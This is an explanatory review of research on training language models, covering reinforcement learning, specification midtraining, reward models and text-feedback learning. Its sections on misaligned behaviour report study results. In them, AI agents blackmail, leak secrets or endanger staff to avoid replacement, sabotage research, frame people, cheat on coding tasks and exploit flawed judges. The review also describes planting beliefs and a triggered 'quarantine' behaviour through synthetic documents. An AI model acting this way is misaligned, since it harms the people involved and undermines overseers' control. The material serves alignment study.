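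On 300 test problems, reinforcement learning raised a fine-tuned model's success rate with one try from 18.7% to 65.7%. The trained model also did better than the starting model at every number of tries tested. With eight tries it solved 88.2% of the problems, more than the 85.7% the starting model solved with 256. With 256 tries it solved 96.3%, including 33 problems the starting model never solved, and it missed only one that the starting model did solve.

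The gap narrowed from 13.0 points with 128 tries to 10.6 with 256, but the starting model's gains were also shrinking. The last three doublings of the number of tries added 5.8, 4.3 and 2.7 points. If that trend continued, the starting model would level off between 90% and 94%, although three numbers are a weak basis for a forecast.

The judges also made mistakes. Experts reviewed 100 answers that the judges had accepted from the reinforcement-trained models and confirmed 90. Since similar judges helped set the reward, the model might have learned to satisfy them. That can't explain the whole improvement, because the model's single-attempt score also rose from 57.3% to 91.9% on Verina, a separate benchmark that checks answers against statements written by experts.

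Training length doesn't seem to explain why Wang and colleagues got a different result from Yue and colleagues. Wang and colleagues trained their model on about 363,000 sampled answers, fewer than the roughly 461,000 that Yue and colleagues used over the 450 steps in their table. Partial credit may have helped Wang and colleagues' model, and so may practice at repairing failed answers using error messages and the judges' comments.

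The tasks were also very different. Qwen2.5's pretraining included a lot of competition maths, whereas Qwen3.8-27B could write an acceptable Lean statement only 4.5% of the time before the team fine-tuned it. There may have been more left to learn in Lean. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier study that fits this explanation. In it, prolonged reinforcement learning widened the range of solvable problems most on tasks where the starting model was weak.

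## Must a model understand the ideas in a specification before it is trained to obey it?

A computer can check a Lean statement and reward a model automatically, but no program can check whether an answer is fair. Developers who want a model to be fair have to describe fairness in a specification, show the model examples, or both. The effect of a description depends on what the model already takes "fair" to mean. Examples are ambiguous because any set of them fits more than one rule.

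### One set of examples, many rules

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 answers about how two people should share a payment. In every case both people worked the same number of hours, and the answer gives each of them half. These examples fit both "split everything equally" and "pay people by the hour". The two rules give different answers only when one person has worked longer.

On the Bayesian account of how a model selects a task, examples $D$ change the relative standing of two rules like this:

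$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid D)}{P(R_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid R_1)}{P(D \mid R_2)} \times \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}.$$

If both rules predict the examples equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1. The model then keeps whatever preference it started with, and another million examples of the same kind won't change it. A developer can add examples on which the rules differ, but nobody can anticipate every situation in which two rules might differ. Alternatively, the developer can change the preference the model starts with by training it on something else first.

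### Asking a model to be unbiased

Early experiments tested whether models already understood a moral idea well enough to apply it on request. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked dialogue models, ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, questions that invite a stereotype. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a taxi, and the model must say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that we can't tell from the text. The team then added a sentence asking for an unbiased answer, without defining bias or explaining how they would score the answer.

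This request cut measured stereotyping in the largest model by about 43%, or by 84% when the model first wrote about how to avoid bias. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that this ability appears at 22 billion parameters. The threshold is hard to interpret on these questions because smaller models showed almost no stereotyping to correct. The researchers' pronoun test is better evidence. Models of every size chose pronouns that partly followed the real share of women in each occupation, but asking them to avoid stereotypes weakened this link only in models with at least 22 billion parameters.

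A test about law school shows that the effect of an instruction depends on what the model takes its words to mean. The 175-billion-parameter model was 3 percentage points less likely to recommend admitting a Black student to a class than an otherwise identical white student. When it was told to be fair and ignore race, and was given a chance to reason about it, the model was 7 points more likely to recommend the Black student. Some people would call that outcome fair, but the model had not ignored race as instructed.

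In *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) later found the ability in a much smaller model, the safety-trained Phi-3, which has 3.8 billion parameters. They did not find it in models with a billion parameters or fewer. They also varied how abstract the request was, from asking for an answer that was "not biased" to asking for the pronoun "they". Models with at least 3.8 billion parameters improved even with the abstract wording. The smaller ones failed even when the request contained the answer, so they may have been unable to follow instructions, rather than unaware of what a stereotype is.

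Reducing bias on request may also take less understanding than it seems to. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues that models aren't sensitive to moral differences and make poor use of feedback.

### Training on one broad principle

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) wrote nine versions of an abstract principle to use in training, which amounts to "do what's best for humanity". A base model with 175 billion parameters picked the answer in each pair that fitted the principle better, and the team trained other models to predict its choices. The base model had not been fine-tuned and had only a few worked examples in its prompt, so its idea of what is good for humanity must have come almost entirely from pretraining.

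The models trained on these choices learned to give lower scores to answers that expressed a desire for power or survival, but this worked well only at 175 billion parameters. Models trained with narrow principles about each trait also improved sharply between 52 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the broadness of the principle can't fully explain why size mattered. The broad principle worked least well on answers in which an AI insisted on having its own identity. The largest model chose correctly in only about 60% of these cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to human welfare.

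Narrow principles gave finer control over particular harms than the broad principle "what's best for humanity". Kundu and colleagues also warn that such a short principle leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. The model's behaviour then depends on what it has learned to associate with those words.

### Explaining the rules before showing examples

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model what a specification means before fine-tuning it on examples of good behaviour. They trained it to predict synthetic documents that discuss the specification and the reasons behind it. These documents look like ordinary pretraining text rather than conversations. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which used similar documents to implant beliefs, found that they work best when they agree with each other and state their claims directly. Realism and credible-looking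 sources mattered much less.

To show that the documents could change what a model learns from examples, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on chats in which an assistant stated its cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value. Before the fine-tuning, they trained one copy of the model on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by American values.

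Both copies then went through identical fine-tuning. The first came to favour cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed these values less strongly.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models with less consistent results. They point out that documents about American values could make a model more pro-American by themselves, without changing what it learns from the chats. To separate the two effects, they measured a value $T$ with and without the documents ($M$) and the cheese chats ($F$), and calculated

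$$T(M, F) - T(\text{no } M, F) - T(M, \text{no } F) + T(\text{no } M, \text{no } F).$$

Suppose the score starts at 40. The documents alone raise it to 50, the chats alone leave it at 40, and the two together raise it to 66. The result is 66 − 40 − 50 + 40 = 16, so the chats had an effect only on the model that had already learned an explanation for them. (The four scores are invented.)

Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were too close to zero to count. Llama had the largest effect for American values, 16 points, but no clear effect for affordability. Baines and colleagues ran each version once and had to reconstruct some of the original data and scoring, whereas Li and colleagues averaged over four runs. An earlier explanation can change what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but not reliably.

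### An agent that is about to be replaced

Li and colleagues also tested the method on *misaligned* behaviour, meaning harmful actions that go against what developers intend. In the test, a model acting as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by, for example, leaking company secrets or putting an employee in danger. The specification drew partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to explain how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The fine-tuning examples were simple single-exchange conversations, nothing like the email task.

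The comparison method used the same kind of examples but no documents. Its answers included written-out reasoning, as in the first stage of *deliberative alignment*, which trains a model to reason about its specification before answering. The table shows how often each model misbehaved, first as reported by Li and colleagues and then as measured by Baines and colleagues on the same released models.

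| Training | Qwen2.5-32B: reported / re-tested | Qwen3-32B: reported / re-tested |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% / 67.4% | 54% / 50.9% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with reasoning | 48% / 47.9% | 14% / 14.0% |
| Documents, then the same fine-tuning | 5% / 3.3% | 7% / 10.7% |

The fall from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B held up on re-testing, though it was slightly smaller, and fine-tuning without the documents produced most of it. In Qwen2.5-32B, the documents made a very large difference. Both models had been instruction-tuned before they saw the documents, so the experiment doesn't show that such documents have to come before all other post-training.

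More fine-tuning data can also replace the documents. Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. When the examples included reasoning, Qwen3-32B needed only about a tenth as many to do equally well if it had also been trained on the documents. But with enough of these examples, misbehaviour on this test fell close to zero with or without the documents.

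The specification's content also mattered. Li and colleagues compared a list of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the reasons for each rule and one that added more detailed rules. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the more detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also mostly gives reasons and keeps firm rules for some especially serious cases.

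### Putting reasons into the examples

A developer can also narrow down what an example means by including the reason in it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used this method to reduce misaligned behaviour in Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time in three scenarios that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

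The team first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts using a prompt with added instructions, such as "be honest" and "respect established rules", and removed those instructions before training. In these transcripts the assistant resisted and also discussed its values and why the harmful option was wrong. Training on the best set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. A refusal alone is consistent with many rules, including "refuse in scenarios that look like this one", and an explanation rules out some of them.

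The team also tried conversations that looked much less like the tests. A user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, without having to resist anything itself. Three million tokens of this advice, about a tenth of the amount in the first set, worked as well as the transcripts with reasons. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Misbehaviour was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, so this doesn't prove that the reasons alone made the difference.

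In separate experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories didn't target blackmail and the constitution doesn't discuss the test scenarios. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would protect a model from rewards that encourage cheating.

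### A word with no earlier meaning

Pretraining already teaches a model something about honesty and harm, so it is hard to test what would happen if the model had no idea what a specification's words meant. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, avoided this problem by adding a new token to a model's vocabulary. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs. In these documents, the AIs behave unsafely in a "quarantine" context, which the new token marks, and behave well everywhere else.

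Next they fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice about money, medicine and extreme sports, using the token in the prompt to tell the model it was in quarantine. They hoped the model would treat the bad advice as belonging to that context. When they tested it without the token, it gave risky advice on similar questions 21% of the time and misbehaved 17% of the time on broader tests. For a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but without the documents, the figures were 49% and 41%.

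So the prompt worked as protection only after midtraining had taught the model what the prompt's key term meant. An ordinary English prompt, which told the model during fine-tuning that it was an assistant that deliberately gives harmful advice, worked at least as well overall. That is what we would expect if pretraining had already taught the model what those words mean. The method didn't work reliably in models from the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts similar to the ones used in fine-tuning could bring the bad behaviour back.

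### Text about how AIs behave

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what its pretraining text led it to expect of an AI. Much of the text about AI is science fiction and discussion of AI risk. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the effect of such text by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then midtraining them on 50 billion. They either removed most discussion of AI from the data or added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved well or badly.

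They then gave each base model questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The synthetic documents described situations similar to those in the first group of questions, but the team made no matching documents for the second group. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI in training | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
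|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The added documents often describe an AI considering a harmful option and deciding against it, so the model learned about the harmful option as well as the right choice. A model trained on almost no text about AI has no such examples to learn from.

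The difference persisted after instruction tuning and preference training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the first group of questions, and the ordinary model did so 34% of the time. Adding the documents only near the end of training also worked. But choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. Tice and colleagues also didn't train their models with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, as developers now do.

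OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) filled both gaps. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, on roughly 340 million tokens of documents about AIs behaving well, and another copy on the same amount about AIs behaving badly. A third copy was trained on neither set. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

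| Test | Good-AI documents compared with bad-AI documents |
|---|---|
| Two-option questions from Tice and colleagues | Better, with the copy that had neither in between |
| Blackmail scenario | Better |
| Difficult trade-offs affecting human well-being | Worse |
| Following OpenAI's own specification | Similar |
| Deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT use | Similar |
| Broadly harmful answers | Similar |
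| Removing safety oversight | Similar |
| Questions about the model's goals | Similar |
| Agent tests of covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks | No significant difference on average |

Only the two-option questions gave results in the expected order, and the differences there were smaller than in the original experiment. On the conversation tests, the model behaved at least as well with either kind of document as with neither, and sometimes much better. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the subject of AI safety more prominent to the model, regardless of how the stories ended.

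These results are weaker evidence against Li and colleagues' method. OpenAI's documents told stories about AIs making choices, whereas Li and colleagues' documents explained a specification. Li and colleagues also followed their documents with examples of good behaviour, and found that the documents alone were far less effective than the two combined. OpenAI's researchers left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so their experiment doesn't test whether the documents would have made later safety training more effective.

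### Knowing a rule and acting on it

A model can learn what a specification contains without becoming disposed to follow it. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this by comparing how well different versions of Claude recalled the constitution with how often they blackmailed someone. Versions with better recall blackmailed less often, so training on the documents seems to have done more than teach Claude to recite them. But the models still answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, which suggests they had learned what Claude was supposed to believe without fully treating it as a description of themselves.

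Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares out work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens that included documents about following the charter, and another copy on the same number of tokens that included documents about saving money. They then trained both copies on 8,192 example assignments in which the charter's crew was also the cheapest. When the two rules later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

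The team then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by ones that contradicted the documents. The charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the money-saving model chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. Yet the charter model could still recite the charter. In conversation, its answers favoured following rules over making a profit about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

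The formula for comparing two rules helps explain why so few examples made the model switch rules. The other 8,028 fit both rules equally well, so they are not evidence for one over the other. The 164 that distinguish between the rules all favour the same one. If each were ten times likelier under that rule, together they would multiply the odds in its favour by $10^{164}$, enough to overcome almost any starting preference. Real models don't follow Bayes' rule this exactly, but switching rules was a reasonable response to the data. This is a problem in practice because real fine-tuning data probably contains some examples that contradict the specification, and a developer may not know which ones.

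Documents gave more protection in the email test. When 2% of Qwen2.5-32B's fine-tuning examples violated the specification, the model misbehaved 31% of the time with the documents and 65% without them. When 20% did, it misbehaved 67% of the time even with the documents, the same rate as before any of this training.

The training method also affects whether a model uses what it knows. In another model, Gemma-4-26B, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when followed by fine-tuning on example assignments, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting the charter word for word, and then chose the cheapest anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring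 them.

When the team fine-tuned models on examples that clearly demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, a model that had never seen the charter learned to follow those five as well as one that had. Earlier knowledge of the charter helped only with the two clauses that the fine-tuning examples left out, raising GLM-4.5-Air's score on them from 19% to 53% and that of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 26% to 37%. Much of this gain depended on worked examples of the two clauses in the documents that taught the charter, and it shrank when the team replaced those examples with general descriptions.

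Fine-tuning a model on part of a specification can make it follow the rest less often. Baines and colleagues taught models about "Python 4", an invented programming language, and then fine-tuned them on programs that used only four of its eight unusual rules. GLM-4.5-Air's use of those four rules rose from 76% to 91%, while its use of the other four fell from 75% to 50%. The programs were consistent with both the full language and a simpler version without the other four rules, and the model moved towards the simpler version.

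## What must a model know to learn from preferences and written criticism?

A developer who can't anticipate every case can let the model answer first and then give it feedback, either as a choice between two answers or as a written criticism. People can choose an answer without explaining why, but their choice contains little information. A criticism can contain much more, provided the model can connect it to the answer being criticized.

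### How much information feedback carries

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only if both answers seemed equally likely to win. If the model was already 90% sure of the winner, the choice carries about 0.47 bits on average.

Disagreement between people lowers the figure further. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an early Anthropic assistant trained on crowd workers' choices. Anthropic's researchers agreed with those choices only about 63% of the time. If we treat the researchers' view as correct and the disagreements as random, one crowd worker's choice tells a model

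$$1 + 0.63 \log_2 0.63 + 0.37 \log_2 0.37 \approx 0.05$$

bits about the correct view. At that rate, it takes at least 20 choices to supply one bit.

Suppose a 200-word answer contains one wrong word. Naming that word identifies one position in 200, which provides $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits, of information about where the mistake is that marking the whole answer as wrong doesn't. A model that can't understand the criticism gets none of this information.

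### Turning comparisons into a reward model

Developers usually pool many comparisons by training a reward model, which can then score new answers. They take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer, which scores every possible next token, with one that produces a single number. If $h(x, y)$ is the network's internal vector after it has processed request $x$ and answer $y$, the score is $r(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y)$. The probability that a person prefers the first of two answers is then

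$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}.$$

If the first answer scores 2 points higher, the predicted probability that people chose it is 0.88. Training lowers $-\log P$ for the answer people chose, so the loss is 0.13 if they chose the first and 2.13 if they chose the second. Lambert notes that developers usually make only one pass through the comparisons, to avoid overfitting.

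The weights $w$ can only use differences that $h$ contains. If a true answer and a false one produce the same vector, they get the same score whatever $w$ is. Training usually adjusts the rest of the network as well, so a reward model can learn new distinctions. But it will more easily learn to use a feature that the network already represents and that correlates with people's choices, such as answer length.

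In an example from Bai and colleagues, reward models compared two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. In one, the assistant admitted that it didn't know. The other was fluent and detailed but said there were 270 electors, when there are 538. The models strongly preferred the second answer. To get this right, a reward model has to know the number of electors or have some other way to detect the error. The models may also have been correctly predicting the crowd workers' choices in their training data, since the workers did little fact-checking and often chose answers with links that didn't work.

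### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Bai and colleagues trained reward models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time they multiplied the number of parameters or comparisons by a fixed factor.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, found that a small model cannot learn to judge some qualities of an answer, however many comparisons it sees. They trained Qwen2.5 models on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, using readers' votes as preferences. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of the tests with objectively correct answers, such as maths and code. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of these tests. Models of every size, however, got better at spotting answers that were irrelevant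 or contained planted errors.

Early in training, the models relied heavily on length. They predicted the votes correctly 82% of the time when readers preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. More data and larger models both reduced this bias.

Training on forum votes also reduced the amount of other preference data a model needed. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of comparisons, with and without the forum-vote training. Each cell shows accuracy without that training, then with it.

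| Test | 7,000 comparisons | 100,000 | 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting deceptively good answers | 78.9% / 86.6% | 81.7% / 82.9% | 83.4% / 85.7% |
| Reasoning | 88.0% / 96.4% | 92.4% / 95.4% | 95.9% / 96.8% |
| Competition maths | 71.0% / 71.6% | 71.8% / 74.4% | 79.0% / 80.2% |
| Chatbot users' preferences | 63.3% / 64.9% | 63.2% / 63.9% | 66.2% / 66.8% |

On the first two tests, but not on maths, 7,000 comparisons after the forum stage worked better than 800,000 without it. The three sets also differ in quality, which matters a lot. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that none of the popular open preference datasets its team tested, nor all of them combined, outperformed the team's carefully selected mixture.

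Ordinary pretraining may already supply much of what a reward model needs. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues trained one model on votes from the whole of Stack Exchange and another on votes from its maths forum alone. The maths model predicted chatbot users' preferences about as well as the first, scoring 62.9% to the first model's 62.8%. Votes on maths answers can't teach a model much about what people like in a poem or a travel plan, so the training probably relied on a general idea of a good answer that the model already had. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, found no significant difference between starting from a base model and from an instruction-tuned one.

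Reward models also inherit preferences from their base models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama favoured "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. The base models' own probabilities showed a similar split, and the difference between reward models persisted when they trained new ones on different kinds and amounts of preference data. One-word answers about the greatest thing ever are rare in preference data, so the comparisons probably provided little information about which word should score highest.

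### The cost for small models

In 2022 many researchers worried about an "alignment tax", a loss of ability caused by training a model to behave well. Bai and colleagues found that this loss depended on the model's size. Reinforcement learning against their reward models made small models much worse at a range of standard tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored better than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it contained some.

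Worked examples show a model what kind of answer a test requires. The larger models therefore seem to have become better at working this out without examples, rather than gaining much new knowledge. They improved on every test except TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models lose less of what they know during fine-tuning.

The size at which the tax disappears isn't fixed. Lambert lists SmolLM3 among the models whose broader test results have improved with preference training. SmolLM3 is small, but it had far more pretraining than the small models of 2022.

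Larger reward models were also harder to exploit. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train an assistant and the other as an independent check. After about 150,000 training samples, the first model's scores rose above the second's, which suggests the assistant was learning to exploit the first model's mistakes. The scores diverged less with larger reward models.

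### Which models could revise an answer

Written criticism is only useful to a model that can act on it. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tested this by giving GPT-3 models sentences with up to ten offensive words and asking them to remove up to three specific words. The revision had to match the target exactly. The 175-billion-parameter model succeeded 38.5% of the time, the 6.7-billion-parameter model 8.2%, and the 1-billion-parameter model 1.7%. Instruction-tuned versions did no better, with the largest at 35.8%, so the instruction tuning of the time probably didn't supply what the smaller models lacked.

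Scheurer and colleagues then used the largest models to learn from criticism of summaries. People described the most important flaw in each summary, and a model wrote five revisions and picked the one that seemed to follow the criticism best. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 to write the chosen revision directly from the original post, without the criticism. A reward model trained on comparisons then picked the best of 64 summaries from the fine-tuned model. People preferred these summaries to human-written ones 50.8% of the time, more often than when the team used either kind of feedback alone.

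The model was poor at choosing the best of its own revisions. People preferred the revision it chose to a random one 56% of the time. They would have preferred the longest revision to a random one 65% of the time.

### Learning to do without the criticism

A model that revises well after criticism may still make the same mistake next time. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts improved the second attempt but hardly changed the first. They tried two ways of improving the first attempt.

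One method trains the model to give its revised answer in response to the original question. Each revision gets a weight equal to its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If one of eight first attempts is right and all eight revisions are right, each revision gets a weight of 0.875. GRPO would compare the revisions only with each other, so every weight would be zero. The other method combines reinforcement learning with training the model to predict the criticism of its own answer.

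A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the criticism, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned from it. The table shows accuracy on the first attempt, with no criticism available.

| Training | Logic puzzles | Shortest-path puzzles | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 3.4% | 37.6% |
| GRPO, one attempt | 37.3% | 38.5% | 52.6% |
| GRPO, two attempts with criticism | 35.2% | 38.4% | 52.3% |
| Learning from revisions | 80.2% | 83.0% | 54.8% |
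| Predicting the criticism | 88.0% | 90.5% | 56.7% |

The critic was about 30 times larger than the model it was helping, so some of the gain may come from the critic's greater skill. But the content of the criticism also mattered, since learning from revisions worked less well when the team replaced the criticism with just a sentence on whether the answer was correct.

### A model as its own teacher

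Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use one model in two roles. The student answers a question $x$, and the teacher is the same model with feedback $f$ added to its prompt. The teacher doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the student's answer and gives each token $y_t$ a new probability, and the advantage of that token is

$$A(y_t) = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

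where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point.

In the paper's example, the model had to write a program returning all the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the teacher's probabilities differed from the student's mainly in the part of the program that set the end of the range. To use invented numbers, if the student gave a token there a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gave it 0.1, the advantage would be −2.2. Tokens to which both give the same probability have an advantage of zero.

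If the model doesn't understand the feedback at all, its probabilities stay the same, every advantage is zero, and it learns nothing. If it misunderstands the feedback, it learns the wrong thing. The method therefore depends on how well the model can already use feedback in its prompt.

Results by model size fit this. On 131 competitive programming problems, the method raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. Its advantage over GRPO was much smaller for smaller Qwen3 models, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse than GRPO. Combining the two methods helped Qwen3-0.6B but slightly hurt Qwen3-8B. Hübotter and colleagues tested nothing larger than 8 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

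The method can also start learning before any attempt succeeds, because an error message contains information even when every answer is wrong. It found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling on problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 tries.

The kind of feedback made a large difference. The "same result" column shows how often the teacher's new answer produced the same test output as the student's failed attempt.

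| Feedback in the teacher's prompt | Teacher before training | Same result | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 32.5% | 13.7% | 39.9% |
| A correct solution from another attempt | 42.4% | 12.1% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 10.1% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the failed attempt | 39.3% | 30.0% | 44.5% |

With both kinds of feedback, the student ended up better than the teacher it started with, which is possible because the teacher improves along with the student. Adding the failed attempt to the prompt made the teacher three times as likely to produce the same output again, even though the teacher also had the feedback.

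Lambert describes a related method that Cursor used as part of training its commercial coding model, Composer 2.5. A model looked for common bugs in Composer's work and inserted hints where it found them. Composer then learned to act as if it had received the hints.

### Copying the wording without the reason

A corrected answer usually changes more than the mistake. Suppose a program crashes on an empty list, and the correction adds a check for empty lists and also renames some variables. If a model understands why the check is needed, it will add similar checks wherever a list might be empty. Otherwise, it may add the same line everywhere, or copy the new variable names too.

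Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared two kinds of feedback in the teacher's prompt. When the teacher had a reference solution, it pushed the student to change tokens throughout its answer, including in correct steps, because the reference used different phrasing and a different approach. When the teacher had a criticism that followed the student's own steps, it mostly pushed the student to change tokens where the reasoning had failed. Training with the criticism gave accuracy 5.27 points higher than training with the reference solution and 16.11 points higher than GRPO. A separate model wrote the criticism, so the student didn't have to find its own mistakes.

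A model may be able to find its own mistakes in some cases. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) compares criticism written by GPT-5 mini with criticism written by the student itself. In one setup, the student learned a new task as well with its own criticism as with the best ordinary fine-tuning. However, the critic could see a reference answer, which makes mistakes much easier to find.

A model can learn to predict criticism without learning to avoid it. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict how its environment would respond to its actions in customer service and app-based tasks. After this training alone, the model did worse at the tasks than before. It improved when it also learned from a copy of itself that had seen the environment's responses. Song and colleagues likewise trained their model to predict criticism while using rewards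 to train it to give better answers.

New kinds of problems are a better test of whether a model has learned the reason for a correction. Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested on the same 131 programming problems, holding back only half of the checks for each program, so their result is little evidence of such learning. In Song and colleagues' experiments, learning from revisions beat one-attempt GRPO by more than 40 points on puzzles like those in training. On MATH-500, its lead was only 2 points after training on a different collection of maths problems, and 4 points with another training collection. The puzzles also left more room for improvement, but the difference is what we would expect if much of what the model learned from criticism applied only to problems like those it had practised.
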